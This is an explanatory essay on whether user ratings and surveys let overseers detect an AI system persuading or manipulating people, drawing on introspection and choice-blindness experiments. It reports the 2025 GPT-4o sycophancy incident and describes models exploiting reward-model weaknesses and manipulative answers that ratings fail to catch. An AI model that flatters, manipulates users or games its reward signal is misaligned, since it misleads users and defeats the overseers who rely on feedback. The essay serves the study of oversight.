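# How well people can report being persuaded, and what this means for AI feedback based on user satisfaction

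## What are ratings and surveys supposed to tell an overseer about an AI system?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program first trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. This training makes the model fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but doesn't make it helpful or safe. To develop those qualities, developers rely heavily on what people think of the model's answers. They pay people to compare answers, put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under them, and send out surveys. They use the results to help train the next version and to help decide whether to release it.

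We call all of these signals satisfaction-based feedback because each records how much people liked an answer or a system. An overseer is anyone responsible for checking whether the system behaves as it should, such as a safety team inside the company or a regulator. Overseers need to know, among other things, whether the system is changing people's opinions or choices in ways those people would object to. They can ask the people, but this works only if people can tell when they have been influenced.

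### Who gives the feedback, and who uses it

Feedback on AI systems classically comes from raters, people whom a developer or contractor pays to compare model answers. A rater reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person judging preferred the second answer. Developers call the record of such a choice a preference label. They ask for comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't yet write the better one themselves, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, with much of the first batches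 wasted. Raters also follow the developer's instructions, which sometimes run to pages, so a label reflects the developer's idea of a good answer as well as the rater's own.

Feedback clicks come from the people the product is for, but they are rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) found that users gave a heart to about one in a thousand of the company's chatbot messages. They trained a model to predict the hearts and used it both as a training target and to screen new versions before release. Over ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

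*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how another Meta team, which trusted clicks less, built characters for people to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training signal came from raters who picked the more engaging of two replies. Data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team gave it a supporting role. They used predictions of whether users would click thumbs-up or carry on chatting to help select training examples. They then tested each released version in a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users, which measured how much people used the product.

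Surveys are the third source. Anthropic's *Data usage*, part of the documentation for the coding tool Claude Code, describes a short prompt to users about how Claude is doing in the current session. The company calls this a simple satisfaction metric and says it won't train on the answers. Anthropic also runs longer interviews, conducted by Claude, and uses the responses to study what users want and how AI affects society, and to improve its models. Unlike a thumbs-up button, a survey could include direct questions about influence.

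### How a choice becomes a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on preference labels. It starts from a model that developers have already tuned on examples of good answers.

1. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and raters' choices between them supply the preference labels.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which predicts from those labels how highly people would rate an answer. It is often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number.
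3. The chatbot's model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Liu and colleagues explain that in the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the model drifts too far from the starting model, because a model trained hard against an imperfect reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually repeat the sequence, collecting more labels and updating the reward model. Some labels now come from AI judges, which makes it easier to collect many labels but can pass on the judges' biases.

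The second step needs a rule that connects choices to scores. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, raters should split evenly. Fitting a reward model means starting from the raters' known choices and adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities match those choices as well as possible.

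A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which answer a rater will prefer from the difference between the two answers' scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73 probability of preferring the first answer as scores of 2 and 1, so no number of preference labels can determine the absolute level of a score. Suppose both answers nudge the reader equally strongly towards the same political opinion. If the rater dislikes the nudge, that lowers both scores equally, and the choice depends on something else, such as length or tone. The reward model can therefore rank one answer above the other without any sign that both were harmful.

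Lambert also complains that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste. A rater who notices and dislikes the slant in one answer may still prefer that answer because it is clearer.

### Liking an answer and being unharmed by it

Developers use ratings to measure whether people liked an answer. They also use the same ratings as evidence that the system did people no harm, and it is easy to slide from the first use to the second. The second use makes ratings an oversight signal, which is a measurement for finding out whether the system is behaving as it should.

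Ratings are fairly reliable for the first use. Han and colleagues compared hearts with a separate measure of satisfaction, whether new users were still active in their second week. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with hearts tracking satisfaction. The team also found that what users like can conflict with safety. Their reward model sometimes gave lower scores to answers that refused a request, because users rarely send a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one. They relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

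OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which the company relied on ratings for the second use. (Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.) In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before launch, some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. The company released the update and began withdrawing it within days. The users' feedback may have been quite an accurate measure of how much they liked the update, but it was poor evidence that the update was harmless.

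A rating reflects unwanted influence only if the person notices the influence, minds it, and lowers the rating because of it, even if they found the answer useful. For example, if 70% of affected users notice, 70% of those mind, and 70% of those lower their rating, only about 34% of the cases show up in the ratings. The overseer still has to work out that these low scores were about influence and not about a slow reply or a wrong date.

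Paid raters complicate the first condition because the person giving the rating may not be the person being influenced. Nie and colleagues used two procedures. In one, raters read a finished conversation and judged the last reply. Such a rater has to recognise that the reply would sway somebody else. This might be easier than noticing one's own persuasion, since the rater has less at stake, or harder, since the rater cannot feel any change of mind. In the other procedure, raters chatted with the character themselves, which puts them closer to a user's position.

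### What influence is

Influence is the difference between a person's attitude or choice after an interaction and what it would have been without it. Statisticians write this as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the attitude or choice with the interaction and Y(0) is the one without it. For example, if a woman rates her support for a proposed tax at 60 on a 0–100 scale after talking to a chatbot, and would have rated it at 50 without the conversation, the influence is 10 points.

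Comparing her opinion before and after can give the wrong measure of influence. If she began the day at 55 and would have fallen to 50 after reading the news, the comparison would show a change of 5 points, half the true influence.

Nobody observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person at the same time. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and a standard reference is Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with an imaginary patient, Joyce, who receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with a new kind of surgery, but her doctors never observe that outcome.

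Researchers can measure persuasion in a group without relying on participants to notice it. They randomly assign people to have the conversation or not, then compare the groups' average attitudes. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political topics with AI models. On average, their attitudes ended up about 10 points away from those of a control group on a 100-point scale. Comparing averages doesn't show which participants were persuaded.

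A user asked "Did the chatbot change your mind?" is in a much weaker position than those researchers. The user knows, more or less, what they think after the conversation, Y(1), but has to remember or imagine what they would have thought without it, Y(0).

### Persuasion, manipulation and whether manipulation must be hidden

The system's effect on a person's beliefs, Y(1) − Y(0), includes learning a fact as well as being deceived by a lie. An overseer who wanted this effect to be zero would have to stop the system from teaching anyone anything, so how the system changes beliefs matters too.

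Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change someone's attitude or behaviour through communication. Its fair form, which philosophers call rational persuasion, gives people reasons or evidence that they can examine and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence that people do not fully know of or understand. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires this lack of awareness, and the answer affects what an overseer can detect from ratings.

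Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They imagine someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, friends parade fine martinis in front of this person, who gives in. The friends have behaved badly, but on this view they have not manipulated the drinker, who knew what they were doing and could weigh it. In the other version, the friends know that the drinker worries about gaining weight, so they post articles online about the calories in alcohol, expecting the drinker to see them. The drinker decides to stay sober without suspecting a plan. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the decision was better by the drinker's own standards, because people can take an attempt to steer them into account only if they know about it.

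In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He openly pressures her by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another, a marketing expert nearing thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the companies do it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

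Klenk also points out that on the hidden-influence view, whether someone has been manipulated depends on how alert they were, and the victim might even share the blame. A car buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to pride would not have been manipulated, although the salesman did just what he would have done to a buyer who fell for it. Klenk proposes instead that manipulators are careless about reasons, meaning that they pick whatever method produces the effect without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to go along. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he renames this the indifference view, because "careless" had suggested lazy people rather than schemers. A system trained purely to raise ratings would come close to this description, though it may not have aims in the sense that Klenk's definition requires.

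If Susser and colleagues are right, victims' reports will tend to miss manipulation. On their definition, influence is manipulation only if the person doesn't spot it in time, so people who have been manipulated don't know to report it when asked for a rating. They may find out later and resent it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats this possibility as a warning sign. If Claude expects that a person would be upset to learn of an attempt to influence them, the attempt may well be manipulative. But someone rating a chat as it ends has not yet learned of the attempt, so the rating won't reflect that reaction.

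Klenk's counterexamples are hard to dismiss, and they make reports look more useful, because the daughter and the marketing expert could both accurately describe what was happening to them. But that meets only the first of the three conditions. The daughter may decide that her father was right to worry, and then she has no complaint to make. Experiments are needed to find out how much of AI systems' influence is open enough for people to notice, and how often those who notice it object.

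## Do people know why they judge as they do?

To mark an answer down for steering them, people have to recognise what steered them. Psychologists test this ability by changing one feature of a situation for some people and not others, measuring how the change affects their judgments, and then asking them what they think affected them.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case that people are bad at explaining their own judgments. They argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind those judgments, and that much of what feels like introspection (looking into one's own mind to report what one thinks, or why) is guesswork. Critics have since undermined a good part of that case, and newer experiments have found people surprisingly accurate about some of their choices.

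### Stockings, detergent and a novel

Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no.

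Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely explain a judgment or choice with a reason that didn't actually cause it. Urging them to be honest won't help, because they already believe the reason they give.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even these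 students were aware of the effect, because for some answers far more students reported it than the pairs could have influenced.

If 20% of the students gave the expected answer with the cue and 10% would have given it anyway, then about half of those who said "Tide" would have said it without seeing the words "ocean" and "moon". For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation.

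People can also report being influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

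These findings don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Where the reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain a response by asking what would plausibly cause it. Someone who says "I enjoyed the party because I liked the people" may just be applying the common idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. Such ideas come from a shared culture and are often right. People should therefore report accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, as when a man dislikes a stranger who has just punched him.

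If this account is correct, people who have only heard a situation described should name the same causes as the people who were in it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this prediction by having participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five things: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participants expected to meet her. The participants judged her on four qualities and then reported how each of the five things had affected each judgment. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed the effects from one-line summaries.

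The results are correlations, which run from 1 (the two sets of numbers rise and fall together) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls).

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

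Participants correctly reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, and observers guessed correctly too. On the other three judgments, participants' reports had almost no relation to what had influenced them, and observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The correlations are less solid than they look, however, because each one compares group averages across just five factors.

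### The lecturer's accent

Another experiment by the same pair more closely resembles an ordinary feedback form. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) studied how an overall impression of a person changes judgments of that person's particular qualities (the halo effect). They showed 118 students a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher who enjoyed class discussion, and the other half saw him play a cold one who gave weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading. The students rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

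Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly over his accent, and the cold group overwhelmingly disliked it. To check that he hadn't simply smiled more in the warm interview, Nisbett and Wilson showed both versions to 34 other students with the sound off. These students rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in the two versions. (A silent film can't show whether his accent softened.)

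The experimenters asked some of the students whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their ratings of his appearance, mannerisms and accent, and most said it hadn't. They asked others whether those traits had affected how much they liked him. Students who had seen the cold version said the traits had made them like him less, when it was mostly their dislike that had lowered their ratings of the traits. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that these students may have been partly right, if his looks and accent really were somewhat off-putting. In that case, the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think those traits hadn't put them off.

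The lecturer experiment is a reason to doubt how independent the scores would be if developers asked raters to score helpfulness, honesty, tone and other qualities separately. Separate scores are an obvious remedy for Lambert's complaint that one number has to stand for all of these. But a chatbot with a warm manner might also earn higher marks for honesty or accuracy, from raters who would sincerely deny that its manner influenced them. The effect on accuracy scores may be smaller, at least among raters who check facts, because a fact is easier to check than the charm of an accent.

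### Did the experiments ask fair questions?

In *Limits on perception of cognitive processes* (1978), Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's thesis as stated. The objection has some force, because Nisbett and Wilson could explain any accurate report by saying that the participant's theory happened to be right. Their comparison with observers partly answers it, because a participant who knew more than the observers would be evidence against the thesis. But when Smith and Miller reanalysed the job-applicant data with what they considered proper statistics, they found clear evidence that the participants did have access to their own mental processes. They urged researchers to ask under what conditions people have such access, rather than whether they have it.

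*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) raises two further problems. Participants may have given the answers that the experiment seemed to call for, and the comparison with observers is confounded. Participants and observers agreed on the intelligence judgments, but this proves little, because both groups were right and could have reached the right answer in different ways.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) explains when people's reports can be trusted. People can report what they attended to if someone asks while the information is still in short-term memory, which can lose its contents within seconds if attention shifts. If the question comes later or is too general, people fill the gaps by inference. In a card-sorting study the paper cites, participants explained each placement, and their reasons matched what they had done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

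Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret a classic experiment that Nisbett and Wilson had used as evidence. In 1931 the psychologist Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving. Within a minute most of them had tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third said that the hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who didn't mention the hint were those who described the solution as arriving in a single step. On this reading, people forgot the hint because the idea followed it so quickly. Nisbett and Wilson's counterevidence is that when Maier gave some participants a useless hint before the useful one, all of them credited the useless one.

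Ericsson and Simon also noticed that participants could not have answered some of the questions from memory. In one study, an experimenter told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked why, but they had never compared themselves with anybody. Memory also can't supply the answer when people are asked how they would have reacted in different circumstances. Asking users whether a chatbot changed their minds raises the same problem, because they have no memory of what they would have thought without the conversation.

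In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks set out four standards for testing whether people are aware of an influence on a decision. The test should avoid pressure towards a particular answer, come as soon as possible after the decision, give people the same cues they had when deciding, and ask only about information relevant to the decision. They argue that the stockings study fails the last standard. Shoppers usually look at items one at a time from left to right. If a shopper prefers each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, and all the pairs are identical, the shopper will always choose the rightmost. The shopper did compare quality, and position mattered only because it set the order. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing apartments from Monday to Thursday and taking the last one, where it would be strange to say that Thursday had unconsciously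 influenced the decision.

The critics show that people often know the reasons they acted on. This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it won't reassure an overseer, who needs to know where those reasons came from. Newell and Shanks give another example, of a diner who orders spinach because it is healthy, and who believes it is healthy because of something their mother once said about iron. The diner can explain the order truthfully without remembering what she said. If the belief had come from a chatbot, the explanation would be just as truthful, but the overseer would learn nothing from it about the chatbot.

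The argument over the stockings is hard to settle because quality may really have been the shoppers' reason. Experiments on choice blindness avoid that difficulty. In these experiments, an experimenter presents people with an option they rejected as though it were the one they chose, and they fail to object. If they then defend it with reasons that apply only to the rejected option, those reasons can't explain their original choice.

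### People who could say how they chose

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for self-knowledge. Its five studies had 1,144 participants in the United States. In three of the studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it afterwards.

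To find out how people had actually chosen, the researchers fitted mathematical models to their choices. In the fullest model, a person gives each option a total value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each x is the option's score on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose someone puts a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on the kitchen, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen, scoring 0.9 on size and 0.2 on the kitchen, gets a total of 0.715. A medium-sized home with a fine kitchen, scoring 0.5 and 0.9, gets 0.555, so this person should choose the large one. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best explain the 100 choices.

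Many people take shortcuts. Some decide on a single attribute, some treat all the attributes they care about as equally important, and some consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The researchers tested models with these shortcuts as well and found that only 40% of people used the full calculation. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

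After making their choices, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts they had used. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

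Morris and colleagues then ran a tougher version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made, and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights and method. The original participants still did better, though they had received no such bonus. For homes, their correlations averaged 0.80 and the observers' roughly 0.63. For films, the averages were 0.57 and 0.32. People evidently knew something about their own choices that observers couldn't work out from seeing those choices.

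Participants could have drawn on memories of past choices, or on beliefs about themselves such as "I'd hate a small home", rather than on introspection. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

The results surprised decision scientists. The team described the homes study to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and the highest was 0.80, which three people gave.

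Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the team's other measures explained why, including questionnaires on how much insight people think they have into themselves. An overseer therefore couldn't identify the people who report reliably by asking them how well they know their own minds.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, developed a similar test, the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. It uses a market research technique that can estimate a person's weights from about a dozen choices. In the first of three studies, people chose 14 times among three houses described on six attributes. They then rated how important each attribute had been and divided 100% among the six. Of the 272 people who completed this, 239 repeated it a day or two later, and the scores were reliable across the two sessions.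 The test also gave consistent results in four areas of choice. In the third study, people who knew their own weights better tended to be happier with what they chose. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if self-knowledge helps people choose well.

Cash and Oppenheimer also warn that studies with a hundred or more choices may tire people into relying on one attribute. This could explain why so many of Morris and colleagues' participants relied on just one. People may be less accurate in reporting how they make more complex decisions outside the laboratory.

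### Which kind of cause is an AI's influence?

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. Morris and colleagues gave people a short list of attributes, told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked about things that anyone would expect to matter. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked about influences that people hadn't considered or would have thought absurd. Someone choosing a home could correctly report that size mattered more to them than the kitchen, yet not know that they favoured whichever home they looked at last. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't set out in a table, and they suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues.

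AI systems can influence people in both ways. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that interest rates may rise, and the user picks a fixed-rate mortgage. The user has a good chance of reporting the argument's influence, because they read it and it is a sensible reason for the choice. But they may not be able to say whether the argument was sound, or what they would have chosen without it.

Other influences are more like the position of the stockings or the lecturer's manner. A chatbot may list one option last, sound more confident about it, or be so pleasant that its advice seems wiser than it is. It may also leave out the best argument on the other side. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be especially poor at reporting the effects of things that didn't happen, because people rarely notice an absence. A user who never saw the missing argument can't name its omission as a cause, however honest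 and reflective they are.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people report whatever explanation seems plausible, their reports will also change with public opinion. As more people hear that chatbots flatter their users, "it was flattering me" becomes a more natural explanation for having liked an answer. Complaints about flattery could then rise even if the amount of flattery stayed the same, and a form of influence that nobody had heard of could spread without complaints.

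Using outside raters may not help much. A rater who reads someone else's conversation is like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who shared the participants' ideas about what affects judgment and so made the same mistakes. Morris and colleagues' observers did worse than the people they were judging, even with money at stake. To help, outside raters would need to look for a particular kind of influence, such as the omission of an argument, and know enough about the subject to notice it.

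## Do people notice when a choice they made is reversed?

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues published the first experiment on choice blindness, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They let people choose, secretly reversed the choice, and then asked for reasons.

Researchers have since found choice blindness with jam, tea, voices and political opinions. They have also found that many people who don't mention the reversal may have noticed it. Both findings matter to an overseer, because a rating form collects only what people say.

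### The card trick

The 120 participants each looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had picked it. Three times, the experimenter used a hidden second card and sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected instead.

Participants objected at once to only 13% of the swaps. Interviews at the end found a few more people who said they had noticed something, but even the most generous count was no more than 26%. The rest of the time, people looked at a face they had turned down moments earlier and explained why they preferred it. Some of their reasons fitted only the wrong face. A follow-up paper, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), gives the example of someone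 who had chosen a dark-haired woman and then said it was because they loved blondes, which could not have been the reason for the original choice.

People also overrated their own alertness. Of the participants who had reported no swaps, 84% said they would notice if someone switched the photographs.

### Do real reasons sound any different?

The card trick gave researchers a set of explanations they knew to be false, which Nisbett and Wilson had lacked. Johansson and colleagues compared these explanations with those people gave for unaltered choices. If people explain a real choice by recalling what influenced them, and a swapped one by making something up, the two kinds of explanation should differ. The team had expected huge differences.

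The researchers repeated the face experiment with 80 people, who each explained six choices, three of which had been swapped. Participants caught 27.5% of the swaps. This left 228 usable explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. About half were short, averaging 20 words. For the others, the experimenter nodded and prompted to keep the participant talking for up to a minute.

The team then compared explanations of chosen and swapped faces on more than 30 measures, including hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, laughter, specific details and the pronoun patterns that earlier research had linked to lying. Only two measures differed, and only in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of people's words when they talked about a face they had really chosen, against 7.8% for a swapped face, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% against 3.7%. With so many measures, a couple of differences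 that size could easily arise by chance. Neither appeared in the explanations from 2005, though those were all short. The method could detect differences between groups, since it found more than twenty between men's and women's explanations.

A true "I liked her eyes" can sound the same as a false one, so the similarity between explanations doesn't show that people make up the reasons for their real choices too. The team concluded only that introspection about some kinds of decision may sometimes be confabulation, which is compatible with the accurate self-reports that Morris and colleagues found. But the similarity does mean that an overseer reading raters' comments can't pick out the genuine reasons by how fluent, detailed or confident they sound.

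### Reversing people's opinions

Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, and in 2006 the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that people might notice a reversal if the question were a moral one. Hall and colleagues tested moral questions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) and political ones in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013). They reversed some of people's survey answers, and people accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. In the political study, the reversals also shifted how people said they would vote. But the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't find out whether any change would last.

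*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run twice at Lund University in Sweden, with 140 people and then with 232. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return control of schools from local councils to the state. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The app had moved two of these across the midpoint of the scale, so that a supporter of the policy now appeared to oppose it, or the reverse. Half the participants only read out the statement and the position shown, while the others also explained why they held that position. Anyone could press a button to change an answer. The researchers waited a week before telling participants about the altered answers.

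Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They were more likely to correct an answer if they had held the original opinion strongly and confidently. People who did better on a short test of reflective thinking also corrected more, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

Participants rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after a week. When they had accepted a false answer, their opinion moved towards it. A week later, between 41% and 47% of these opinions were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from where they had started, compared with between 12% and 17% for answers that the app had not changed. When participants had corrected the false answer, their opinions hardly moved.

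However, people decided for themselves whether to correct an answer, so those who accepted a false one may have held their opinion less firmly to begin with. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, about half of which people left uncorrected, with the untouched ones, because the app chose at random which to alter. By that comparison, the false answers moved opinions by 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, the effect was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

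Defending a position one never took may well strengthen it, but these experiments don't establish by how much. When people accepted a false answer, their opinions were still about 20 points off after a week if they had argued for it, and about 10 points off if they had only acknowledged it. But the people who had to argue also corrected somewhat more answers, perhaps because talking made them realise that something was wrong, so the false answers they still accepted may have concerned the opinions they cared about least. Across all altered answers, arguing added only about 3 points to the immediate shift, which could be chance in either experiment. Among people who accepted the false answer, those who argued for longer didn't shift further.

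### Why the figures vary so much

Other experiments have found quite different detection rates. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found 20 women's faces, from 1 to 10, and later showed them some of their ratings changed by three points. Two newer studies, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), swapped pictures on a computer screen.

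| Study | What the researchers altered | Alterations people reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005 card trick | Choice between two faces | 13% |
| Marchant and colleagues | Choice between two faces, on a screen | about 20% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Rating of a face | 41% |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Political opinion | 48% and 50% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Choice between two colour photographs, on a screen | 56% |
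| Grassi and colleagues | Choice between two faces, on a screen | 60% |

The studies differ in too many ways for the table to show what makes a swap easy to catch. For example, Grassi and colleagues swapped eight pictures per person, compared with three in the card trick. People objected more often to later swaps, and only 10 of the 41 people (24%) who saw colour photographs objected to the first swap.

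People also seem to notice more reversals when the options are familiar or the question matters to them personally. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between chocolate brands they knew caught about 85% of swaps. In another study they cite, people answered questions about their own misdeeds, such as cheating in an exam, and caught nearly every altered answer. But a large difference between the options doesn't guarantee that people will notice a swap. When Hall and Johansson's group set up a tasting stall in a supermarket, shoppers caught no more than a third of the swaps between jams or teas. Even when the group swapped cinnamon apple jam for bitter grapefruit, or swapped teas that differed as drastically, people caught fewer than half of the swaps.

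Sagana and colleagues tested whether people miss swaps because they have forgotten their original ratings. After the rating task, they told participants that some ratings had been false and asked them to recall the originals. People gave the false rating as their own only 2.7% of the time. They recalled the exact original in about 46% of cases, whether or not it had been altered, and those who had missed an alteration did not do significantly worse than those who had caught it. Some may have judged the face afresh instead of remembering, and answers drifted slightly towards the false rating. Still, most people who had accepted a false rating could come close to the original when asked, so it seems they hadn't checked the rating they saw against the one they remembered.

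Marchant and colleagues gave people such a reason without mentioning swaps. Their 77 students chose between faces on a computer and explained each choice by clicking one of seven buttons, including one labelled to say that they had chosen the other card. Partway through, a fake error message stopped the program for two of the three groups. An actor playing a researcher came in to fix it, acting competent in front of one group and incompetent in front of the other. Before the interruption, all the groups reported between 11% and 15% of swaps. At the next swap, 44% of the students who had seen the incompetent researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who had seen the competent one and 13% of those who had no interruption. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

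The groups had fewer than 30 people each, so the 44% is a rough figure, but two further experiments with different cues also found more reports when the experimenters seemed less reliable. Students who had seen the researcher struggle may have watched the screen more carefully or felt freer to say that the computer was wrong. The button recorded only whether they spoke up, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

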